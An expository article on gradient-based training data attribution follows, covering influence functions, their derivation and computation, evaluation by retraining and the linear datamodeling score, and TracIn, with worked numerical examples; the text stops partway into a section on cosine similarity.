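# Gradient-based training data attribution: from influence functions to update directions shared by many documents

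## What does it mean to trace a model's behaviour to its training documents?

Training data attribution is the attempt to identify which training examples made a machine-learning model behave as it does. For example, if a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, an engineer might want to know what in the training data led to the mistake. The answers help with debugging and with choosing what to train on next, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues note in *dattri-LLM* (2026). Here, a *document* is any single training example, such as a web page, an instruction paired with its answer or an image paired with its label. The *query* is the output under investigation.

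Most methods that scale to large models start from gradients, so the background begins there.

### Gradients and updates

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Large language models have billions of them. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss*, which measures how badly the model's output fits a document. A language model's loss on a text is high when the model gave low probability to the *tokens* (words or pieces of words) that came next.

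The *gradient* of the loss on a document is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. A step of *gradient descent* moves every parameter a little way against its entry:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $z$ for the document, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. One training step on a single document changes the parameters by $\eta$ times the document's negative gradient. This negative gradient is the document's *update direction*. In practice, training averages the gradients of a whole batch of documents, and common optimisers rescale each entry of the average using a running record of earlier gradients. Each document still contributes its own gradient to the batch.

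A model with two parameters, fitted to four documents, can show how this works. Each document has an input $x$ made of two numbers and a target $y$. The model predicts $x\cdot\theta$, and the loss is $\tfrac12(x\cdot\theta-y)^2$, so the gradient is $(x\cdot\theta-y)\,x$, the error times the input. The best fit to all four documents is $\theta=(1,1)$.

| Document | Input $x$ | Target $y$ | Prediction at $\theta=(1,1)$ | Gradient |
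|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | (−1, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | (0, −0.25) |
| D | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | (0, 0.25) |

A and B have the same input but different targets, and so do C and D, so the best fit is halfway between the two targets in each pair. Training is finished at this point because the four gradients add up to zero, although none of them is zero individually.

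Let the query be $x=(1,1)$ with target $y=3$. The model predicts 2, which gives a loss of 0.5 and a gradient of (−1, −1). One extra step on A with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameters to (1.1, 1), raises the prediction on the query to 2.1 and cuts the query's loss to 0.405. The same step on B instead lowers the prediction to 1.9 and raises the loss to 0.605. Training on one document can change the loss on another, and gradient-based attribution uses the gradients of both to estimate that change.

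Language models are trained in stages, and it matters which stage an attribution covers. *Pretraining* fits the model to an enormous general corpus, mostly web text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a much smaller set of documents, chosen to teach a task or a style of answering. It often uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to each layer. *LoRA* (2021) cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with full fine-tuning.

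That reduction also makes attribution easier, because a document's gradient needs entries only for the added matrices. Liu and colleagues point out that without it, the gradient of one document can have billions of entries.

### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if a document had been missing from its training set. This change is the document's *leave-one-out effect*, and the direct way to measure it is to retrain the model without the document and compare the predictions.

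In the four-document model, refitting without A leaves only B to constrain the first parameter, which drops to 0. The new fit is (0, 1), the prediction on the query falls to 1, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 2. A's effect is therefore 1.5, where a positive number means that the document lowers the loss on the query. Without B, the fit is (2, 1), the prediction is 3 and the loss is zero, so B's effect is −0.5. C's effect is also 1.5, and D's is also −0.5. C has the same effect as A even though its gradient is only a quarter as long, which suggests that a gradient's length is a poor guide to how much its document matters.

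The direct way is infeasible for a real language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually complete figures, because the Allen Institute for AI released this family of models along with the data. The pretraining mix contains 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors and cost about $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages attached to it took about 47 of those days. Repeating the whole run once per document on the same processors would take almost 600 million years.

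In 2017, when models were far smaller, Koh and Liang already called retraining for each document prohibitively slow. To avoid it, they used the *influence function*, a formula that estimates the leave-one-out effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss.

Training starts from random parameters and takes the documents in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the counterfactual should be about how removing a document shifts the whole distribution of models. In a small regression problem, they found one training example whose removal moved the average prediction only modestly but sharply widened the spread between runs. Ranking examples by averages alone would have put it below another example and missed its effect on the spread. Most of the literature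 uses averages, which seems a reasonable place to start for most purposes.

### Containing the answer and causing it

Suppose a model correctly names the country where a certain college is located. Searching the training data for pages that state this fact can find documents that support the answer, but these are not necessarily the documents that led the model to give it. In experiments, the two sets of documents have differed.

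In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter language model on abstracts labelled with the facts each one states. Then they took 50 queries that the fine-tuned model answered correctly, removed a group of abstracts chosen to match those queries, and fine-tuned again. Removing the abstracts labelled as stating the facts cut accuracy by 12%. Removing the closest matches according to BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, cut accuracy by 10%. Removing the abstracts picked by TRAK, the gradient-based method the paper introduced, cut it by 34%.

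The 12% figure is striking because the model still answered most of the queries without any of the labelled statements of the fact. Park and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The labels may contain errors, although they doubt that errors explain so large a gap. The model might combine two documents, one stating that the largest pyramid is in Giza and the other that Giza is in Egypt, neither of which alone answers a question about the pyramid's country. It might also learn a pattern of wording. For example, an abstract that calls a person from Bulgaria "Bulgarian" could help it call a person from Korea "Korean".

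Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar split at a much larger scale, with a model of 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its pretraining corpus. For 84.5% of the facts they tested, BM25 ranked a passage stating the fact among its top ten. Their gradient-based method, TrackStar, did so for 51.5%. But when they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer about two and a half times as much as BM25's. This result points the same way as the retraining evidence but is weaker, because adding a step at the end of training is different from removing a passage from the middle of it.

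Chang and colleagues use "attribution" for finding text that states the fact and "influence" for finding text that changes the prediction. But in "training data attribution", the name of the field, "attribution" has the second, causal meaning.

### Three ways to check an attribution

Park and colleagues warn that reading the top-ranked documents and judging whether they look right is subjective and unreliable. The experiments above show why, since a document can matter much more or much less than its content suggests. Researchers mostly rely on three measures instead.

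Many methods are designed to estimate **the leave-one-out effect**, so comparing their scores with it is the most literal test. But removing one document out of thousands changes a model very little, and the randomness of training can easily obscure that change. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) defines an expected leave-one-out effect, averaged over training runs, and notes that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs.

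The check in *LoRIF* (2026) took 2,550 training runs to cover just 50 training examples of GPT2-small, a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run), the researchers trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one of the examples. They removed the example from its original batch without shifting the later batches, so that the paired runs differed as little as possible.

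**The linear datamodeling score** replaces the removal of one document with the removal of many. Park and colleagues defined it as follows. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size. Train a model on each and record its output $f(S_j)$ on the query, measured so that higher is better. Next, add up the scores $\tau_i$ that the attribution method gave to the documents in each subset, and treat the sum as the method's prediction. The score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the real outputs and the predicted ones, averaged over many queries:

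$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that the method put all the retrained models in the right order, and a value near 0 means that its predictions were useless. In the four-document example, suppose a method gives A and C a score of 1.5 each and B and D a score of −0.5 each. The scores add up to 2.5 for the subset without B and 0.5 for the subset without A. The method therefore predicts a lower loss on the query without B than without A, which is correct, as the actual losses are 0 and 2. Adding up scores assumes that each document's contribution is independent of which others are present. Park and colleagues note that the vast majority of attribution methods make this assumption, explicitly or implicitly.

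They estimate that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough. Researchers can reuse these models for every query and method they compare, so this takes far less compute than leave-one-out testing. It is still infeasible for full-scale pretraining, where even one run is expensive, as Chang and colleagues observe.

Random variation between training runs also lowers this measure. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that for ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the measured value equals the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. Here $R$ is the number of training runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, the paper estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43, so a flawless attribution method would score only about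 0.77 with the customary five runs per subset, and about 0.48 with a single run. For a language model fine-tuned on a question-answering task, $\lambda$ was only 0.19, so the score drops only slightly. A middling score may therefore reflect the training procedure as much as the attribution method, and raw scores from different models are hard to compare. The paper corrects for the noise by estimating it from as few as two runs per subset, which matches the accuracy of the five-run version with two to five times fewer retrainings.

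**Recall of documents known to be relevant** needs no retraining for each removal. The researcher has to know in advance which documents a good method ought to find, and then counts how many of them it ranks near the top. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, secure that knowledge by inventing the facts. They use LoRA to fine-tune a model with 4 billion parameters on, for example, documents about a made-up function that always returns the same made-up value. Nothing in pretraining could have taught the model this, so the documents about the function must be the source. If $N$ documents teach a fact, *Recall@N* is the share of them that appear among the method's $N$ highest-ranked documents. Finding 40 out of 50 in the top 50 gives 0.8. (Chang and colleagues use the name differently: their recall@10 is the share of facts for which at least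 one passage stating the fact makes the top ten.)

A document in ordinary text can contain an answer without having caused the model to give it. Testing with invented facts makes this much less likely but doesn't rule it out. BM25 did well throughout these tests without using the model at all, because the made-up names appear both in the query and in the documents that teach the fact. High recall therefore doesn't prove that a method has detected anything about how the model learned.

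Repetition also makes the measures disagree. When fifty documents state the same fact, deleting any one probably changes the model's answer very little, because the other forty-nine remain. Each document's leave-one-out effect is then close to zero, but all fifty count as correct answers for recall.

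## How did Koh and Liang estimate the effect of removing a training example?

Koh and Liang used calculus to work out, from a single trained model, what would happen if a document counted very slightly more or less in training. They then scaled up the result to estimate the effect of removing the document altogether. The idea came from statistics, where it was already 45 years old.

### Origins in statistics

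The *jackknife* is a method for estimating how much a statistic would vary from one sample to another. It leaves out each observation in turn and recomputes the statistic every time. Jaeckel, in the Bell Laboratories memorandum *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (1972), noted that leaving out an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel instead gave the observation slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the difference shrank to zero, which turns the recomputation into a derivative. Suppose an estimate $\theta$ solves the equation $\frac1n\sum_i h(X_i,\theta)=0$, where the $X_i$ are the observations. Then the derivative with respect to the weight $w_k$ of observation $k$ is

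$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_k}=-\frac{h(X_k,\theta)}{\frac1n\sum_i h'(X_i,\theta)}$$

where $h'$ is the derivative of $h$ with respect to $\theta$. If $h$ is the gradient of a loss, this is already the influence formula for a model with one parameter: a gradient divided by a curvature.

Hampel (1974) used essentially the same derivative, the *influence curve*, to study how robust an estimate is to small changes in the data. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980), Cook and Weisberg used influence to find the few cases that can affect a regression so strongly that the fitted model reflects their peculiarities more than the overall pattern. Their datasets were small, and one had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

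Koh and Liang took the general formula from Cook and Weisberg's book *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982). They added a way to compute it for much larger models and evidence that it still works when its assumptions fail.

### Deriving the formula

Let the training set contain $n$ documents $z_1,\dots,z_n$. Training minimises the average loss $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i\ell(z_i,\theta)$ and arrives at the parameters $\hat\theta$. Now give one document $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$:

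$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\big\{R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\big\}$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original model. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ cancels the document's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0$$

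Call the movement of the parameters $\Delta=\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\Delta$ is small too, and each gradient at the new parameters is roughly the gradient at the old ones plus the second derivatives times $\Delta$:

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]+\big[H+\varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx 0$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at $\hat\theta$. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change.

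Two terms drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because training had already reached a minimum. The term that multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$ is a product of two small quantities and is negligible next to the rest. That leaves $H\Delta\approx-\varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$, and so

$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

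This is the document's influence on the parameters. To get its influence on a query $q$, the chain rule multiplies by the query's own gradient. The rate at which the query's loss changes is then $-\nabla\ell(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign. Dropping it gives the *influence score*, which is positive when the document lowers the loss on the query:

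$$I(z,q)=\nabla\ell(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Since removal means $\varepsilon=-1/n$, the formula predicts that removing the document will raise the query's loss by $I(z,q)/n$.

The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a true minimum of the training loss. It also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable, so that the Hessian exists, and strictly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction. Strict convexity ensures that the Hessian has an inverse and that the loss has only one minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets all these conditions. Neural networks generally don't, which is why the tests below matter so much.

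### What each factor does

The document's gradient measures how strongly the document pulls on each parameter. At the minimum of the training loss, the pulls of all the documents cancel out. If one document is given extra weight, the parameters move until the pulls balance again. The inverse Hessian converts the extra pull into the distance moved, which is short in directions where the loss curves steeply and long where it is nearly flat. The query's gradient then converts that movement into an estimated change in the query's loss.

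Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples to a change in the parameters. The loss is flat in directions that few examples constrain, so an example with an unusual feature meets little resistance and has more influence.

Documents with a high loss also gain influence, and logistic regression shows why. This simple classifier turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. If the label $y$ is 1 or −1 and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model gives the correct label a probability of $\sigma(y\,\theta\cdot x)$. The score becomes

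$$I(z,q)=y_q\,y\;\sigma(-y_q\,\theta\cdot x_q)\;\sigma(-y\,\theta\cdot x)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\,\theta\cdot x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label for the training document. It is 0.01 for a document that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence, and 0.5 for one where the model assigns both labels equal probability. Other things being equal, the second document has fifty times the influence of the first.

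To test whether both parts were necessary, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They computed the scores for a test image of a 7, leaving out one part at a time. Without the factor for the training image's loss, many training images that should have scored near zero got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the dot product of two images. With both parts included, many of the harmful images were 7s. These were so different from the test image, to the model, that training on them made it less likely to classify that image as a 7.

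### The four-document example

In the four-document model, the Hessian of the loss on a single document with input $x$ is $x\,x^\top$, whatever the target. Averaging over the documents gives $H=\text{diag}(0.5,\,0.125)$, so the loss has a curvature of 0.5 along the first parameter and 0.125 along the second. The inverse is $\text{diag}(2,\,8)$, and the query's gradient is (−1, −1).

| Document | Gradient | Product with the query's gradient | Influence score | Predicted change in query loss on removal | Actual change after refitting |
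|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | (0, −0.25) | 0.25 | 2 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| D | (0, 0.25) | −0.25 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The raw product is four times as large for A as for C. Their influence scores are equal, and so are the actual effects of removing them, because C's gradient is a quarter the size of A's but acts on a parameter with a quarter of the curvature.

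The predicted sizes are less accurate. Refitting without A raises the query's loss by 1.5, three times the prediction. Half of the 1.0 shortfall arises because the formula predicts that removing A moves the first parameter by 0.5, when it actually moves by 1. The formula's Hessian still includes A, which supplies half of the curvature along that parameter. Removing A leaves only B's half of the curvature, so the parameter moves twice as far as predicted.

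The rest comes from the query's loss, which is half the square of the error. As the error goes from 1 to 2, the loss rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2. The formula treats the loss as a straight line with a slope of 1, so it gives a rise of only 1.

For B the prediction is exactly right, but only because two errors happen to cancel. The parameter again moves twice as far as predicted. If the query's loss were linear, this would lower it by 1 instead of the predicted 0.5, but its curvature cancels the extra 0.5.

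Removing one of four documents is a large change. If the training set held 100 copies of each document, the formula would predict that removing one copy of A raises the loss by 0.005, and the actual rise would be about 0.00504.

A large training set doesn't guarantee such accuracy if the model is also large. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that the formula typically underestimates the effect of removals even in logistic regression, and they attribute this to the Hessian staying fixed. They correct for it by multiplying each document's estimated effect on the parameters by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$, the *leverage*, is roughly the share of the curvature in the document's own direction that the document itself contributes. All four documents in the example have a leverage of 0.5, so the correction doubles the estimated movement from 0.5 to 1, which is exactly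 right.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the predicted and actual effects of removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples at a time, using five datasets of images, emails and sounds. The corrected estimates agreed with the results of refitting in nearly every case. The correction mattered most when there were about as many parameters as training examples, or more. It made little difference when there were far more examples than parameters, or when the model was fitted with a strong penalty on large parameters.

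### Computing the scores without building the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries. With $n$ training examples, building and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. A network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries.

Koh and Liang avoid this by multiplying in a different order. For each query they first compute a single vector, $s=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(q,\hat\theta)$, and then score each document by taking the dot product of $s$ with that document's gradient. In the four-document example $s$ is (−2, −8), and its dot product with A's gradient is 2, as before. Computing $s$ takes the most computation, and they do it only once per query, however many documents they score.

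Computing $s$ only requires multiplying the Hessian $H$ by one vector at a time, which can be done without constructing $H$ itself. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. We can approximate it by computing the gradient at $\hat\theta$ and at $\hat\theta + \delta v$ for a small $\delta$, then dividing the difference by $\delta$. Pearlmutter's 1994 algorithm gives the exact product with about as much computation as a gradient takes.

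Koh and Liang describe two ways to get from such products to $s$. One is *conjugate gradients*, a standard method for minimising quadratic functions. If $v$ is the query's gradient, then $s$ is the vector $t$ that minimises

$$\tfrac12\,t^\top Ht-v^\top t$$

because the gradient of this expression, $Ht-v$, is zero exactly when $t=H^{-1}v$. Each step needs one product with the full Hessian, which means a pass over all $n$ documents and about $np$ operations. An exact answer can take $p$ steps, though far fewer usually give a good approximation.

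The other way is a stochastic method by Agarwal and colleagues known as LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm). It builds up the inverse from a series, $H^{-1}=I+(I-H)+(I-H)^2+\dots$, which amounts to starting from $s_0=v$ and repeating

$$s_j=v+(I-H)\,s_{j-1}$$

In the four-document example, the first entry of $s$ starts at −1, moves to −1.5 and then −1.75, and comes within 1% of its limit of −2 after 6 steps. The second entry starts at −1, moves to −1.875 and then −2.64, and takes 34 steps to come within 1% of its limit of −8. The estimate converges most slowly in the flat directions, where the inverse Hessian matters most.

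Koh and Liang replace $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly chosen document, which equals $H$ on average. Each step then takes about $p$ operations instead of $np$. They run $t$ steps, repeat the procedure $r$ times and average the results to reduce the noise. Scoring every document for one query takes on the order of $np+rtp$ operations. They found this method significantly faster than conjugate gradients.

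It is still slow for larger networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) notes that accurate results often take thousands of steps, each of which takes at least as much computation as a gradient. Memory is less of a problem because, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), memory use grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

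Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the stochastic method to text classifiers built on BERT, an early language model. Scoring the training examples for one query took about 10 minutes on a single graphics processor, even though they used only 10,000 examples and fine-tuned only the last four of BERT's twelve layers.

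### Damping

The series fails if the Hessian has negative curvature in any direction, which can happen when training stops early or the loss isn't convex. To prevent this, Koh and Liang use *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction by replacing $H$ with $H+\lambda I$. A large enough $\lambda$ makes all the curvatures positive. This has the same effect as penalizing the squared size of the parameters.

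Damping also speeds up the calculation but changes the answer. With $\lambda=0.125$ in the four-document example, the curvatures become 0.625 and 0.25, and the slower entry of $s$ settles in 16 steps instead of 34. A's score falls from 2 to 1.6 and C's from 2 to 1, even though removing either document has the same effect. Adding the same constant to every curvature increases small curvatures by a larger proportion, so damping reduces the influence that documents gain from rare features.

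In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) worked out how damping and the other settings affect the stochastic method. They showed that the method is equivalent to gradient descent on the quadratic function above, using random samples instead of the full data. The number of steps it needs is therefore roughly proportional to the largest curvature divided by the damping. For a damping of 5, they recommend at least 500 steps for the 1.3-billion-parameter language model OPT and at least 2,000 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. They replaced the ordinary Hessian with a variant that has no negative curvature.

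They also found that one training example per step, as in Koh and Liang's basic version, isn't always enough. The method can fail to converge even when the step size suits the full Hessian, because the curvature of a small sample can be much higher than the average. ResNet-18, an image classifier, needs about 100 images per step. Mistral needs about 200 tokens, which is less than a page of text.

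### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang began with a case that meets the assumptions, a logistic regression that sorts MNIST images into the ten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative. For each of these, they retrained the model without it and found that the change in the test image's loss closely matched the prediction.

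The stochastic method was also accurate with 10 repeats of 5,000 steps, a total of 50,000 samples, which is fewer than the number of training images. A single repeat gave noisier scores but still identified the most influential images. The setting was favourable by Rubinstein and Hopkins's standards because there were seven training images for every parameter.

Koh and Liang next tested a case that broke two of the method's assumptions. They trained a small convolutional neural network (a type of network designed for images) on a tenth of MNIST. They kept it to 2,616 parameters because they had to retrain it many times. After 500,000 training steps it still hadn't reached a minimum, since another 500,000 steps cut the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had negative curvature, so they used a damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted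 and actual changes was 0.86.

Koh and Liang partly explain why the scores remain useful when training stops before reaching a minimum. In that case $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is not zero, and the parameters would keep moving even if no document's weight changed. They show that, to a first approximation, this extra movement is the same whichever document gains weight, so it shifts every document's predicted effect equally and doesn't change their ranking.

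The 0.86 correlation deserves some caution because Koh and Liang didn't retrain the network from scratch after removing an image. They continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps. This keeps the new network close to the old one, which is the situation the formula describes, but the image's effects from earlier in training may persist. Klochkov and Liu recount that later researchers found poorer agreement with retraining in deeper and wider networks.

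**A loss with a kink.** The third test used a linear *support vector machine*, a classifier whose loss lacks the necessary derivatives. This hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-m)$, where $m$ measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. It falls linearly until $m$ reaches 1 and is zero from there on. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, beyond which the example no longer affects the parameters. The resulting scores considerably overestimated the effect of removing training examples.

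Koh and Liang left the trained classifier as it was but computed the scores with a smooth curve in place of the hinge:

$$t\,\log\!\big(1+e^{(1-m)/t}\big)$$

This curve follows the original more closely as $t$ gets smaller. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 with $t=0.001$ and still 0.91 with $t=0.1$. This was encouraging because many neural networks contain similar kinks, although the model in the test was linear.

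Han and colleagues ran a coarser check on their BERT classifiers by removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores for a query and retraining. In sentiment classification, the model's confidence in its original prediction fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% after removing a random 10%. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, it fell by 11.6%, while random removal made almost no difference. Removing the examples with the most negative scores should have raised confidence, but the increases were only 0.2% and 2.0% on the two tasks. The scores were therefore much better for identifying examples that supported a prediction than examples that worked against it.

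### What they used it for

In one use of their method, Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that both correctly identified the same photograph of a fish. They had trained both to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each animal. One was a support vector machine that compared images pixel by pixel. The other was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network in which they trained only the top layer.

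For the support vector machine, the most influential training images were those whose pixels were similar to the test image's. Among these, images of fish mostly helped the model recognise the fish in the test image, while images of dogs mostly hurt. Pixel similarity mattered much less for Inception, and images of either animal could help or hurt. Some of the most helpful photographs were of dogs, which a search for similar images would have missed.

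Koh and Liang also used their influence estimates to find out why a model fails on a particular group. They used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital with a logistic regression. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 had been. A model trained on the remaining data made wrong predictions for many of the children in the test set.

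The influence scores revealed the cause. For a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified, the 4 children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The one who hadn't been readmitted had a strongly helpful score, and the other three had strongly harmful ones. Inspecting the model's parameters did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child.

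Koh and Liang also traced the effect to a feature of the records. They used a variant of the formula that estimates the effect of changing a training example from $z$ to $z'$ instead of removing it. This variant replaces the example's gradient with the difference between the two gradients, $\nabla\ell(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$. Applying it to the four children, they found that the marker for being a child contributed substantially to the influence of those records. The test was hard because only 4 records in 20,000 were responsible, but easy because so few children remained that almost nothing else in the data constrained the weight on that marker.

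The third use, finding mislabelled training examples, needed no query. Mislabelled examples tend to affect the model unusually strongly, so Koh and Liang scored each example by $I(z,z)$, which estimates how much the loss on that example would rise if it were removed from the training set. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 emails in a spam-detection dataset and simulated a person who checks emails in order of this score and corrects the wrong labels. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or starting with those of highest loss.

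Koh and Liang also showed that someone with access to the training data could use influence scores to find barely visible changes to training images that make a model misclassify chosen test images.

All of this concerns small changes to the training data. An analyst might want to know how all the patients from one hospital affect the model. Adding up the patients' scores gives an estimate, but the formula works only if the model doesn't change too much, and removing a whole hospital could change it a lot. Koh and Liang left the influence of such subpopulations as an open question.

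## How is comparing gradients related to computing influence?

The inverse Hessian accounts for most of the computation in an influence score. Several popular methods leave it out and compare the query's gradient directly with the document's. They estimate how one training step on the document would change the query's loss, which is a narrower question than how the loss would differ if the document had been left out of training.

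### One training step

A step on document $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$. If the movement is small, the query's loss changes by about the query's gradient times the movement:

$$\ell(q,\theta_{\text{new}})-\ell(q,\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

The product on the right is the *gradient dot product*, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Like the influence score, it is positive when the document lowers the query's loss.

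In the four-document model, the product for A is 1, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the query's loss by 0.1. The loss actually fell by 0.095. For B, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1, and the loss rose by 0.105. The gaps come from the curvature of the query's loss.

An identity in Liu and colleagues helps to explain what makes the product large. Take a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. Let $a_t$ be the layer's input at token $t$ of one document, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. With $a'_s$ and $g'_s$ for the other document, the product of the two gradients is

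$$\sum_t\sum_s\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(g_t\cdot g'_s)$$

The product is therefore large when the two documents give the layer similar inputs and require similar changes to its output. A and B have the same input but opposite errors, so their product is −1. A and C have orthogonal inputs, so their product is 0.

### TracIn

Training takes many steps, and Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed adding up the products over those steps. They began with an idealised version of their method, TracIn, which assumes that training uses one document at a time. It measures the query's loss before and after each step and credits the fall or rise to the document used in that step. The credits of all the documents add up exactly to the total fall in the query's loss during training.

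This would mean choosing the query before training starts. The practical version replaces each recorded change with the learning rate times the gradient product, and it uses only a few *checkpoints*, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_i\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint and $\eta_i$ the learning rate leading up to it. The formula assumes that training visits each document once between checkpoints.

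In a test on a network with 240,000 parameters trained on MNIST, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the changes in loss predicted by the one-step approximation and the actual changes. The choice of checkpoints was a bigger source of error. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final one did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened. Their search for mislabelled photographs also gave different results at different checkpoints, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 (an *epoch* is one pass through the training data) and more trucks at epoch 150.

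Finding mislabelled examples was also their main test. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked each image by its score with itself. To save computation, they applied both methods only to the last layer. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. But the product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so the test mainly shows that wrong labels produce long gradients, and is weak evidence that TracIn can match documents to the right queries.

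TracIn and influence functions also treat duplicates differently. Deleting one of two copies may change almost nothing, but TracIn credits both copies for the training steps that used them. Garima and colleagues count this as an advantage, which it is for finding where a behaviour came from, but not for predicting the effect of a deletion.

A more serious problem is that TracIn counts every step in full, even if later training undid its effect.

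### Comparing directions only

*Cosine similarity* divides the product by the lengths of both gradients:

$$\cos(z,q)=\frac{\nabla\ell(q,\theta)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell(q,\theta)\rVert\,\lVert\nabla\ell(z,\theta)\rVert}$$

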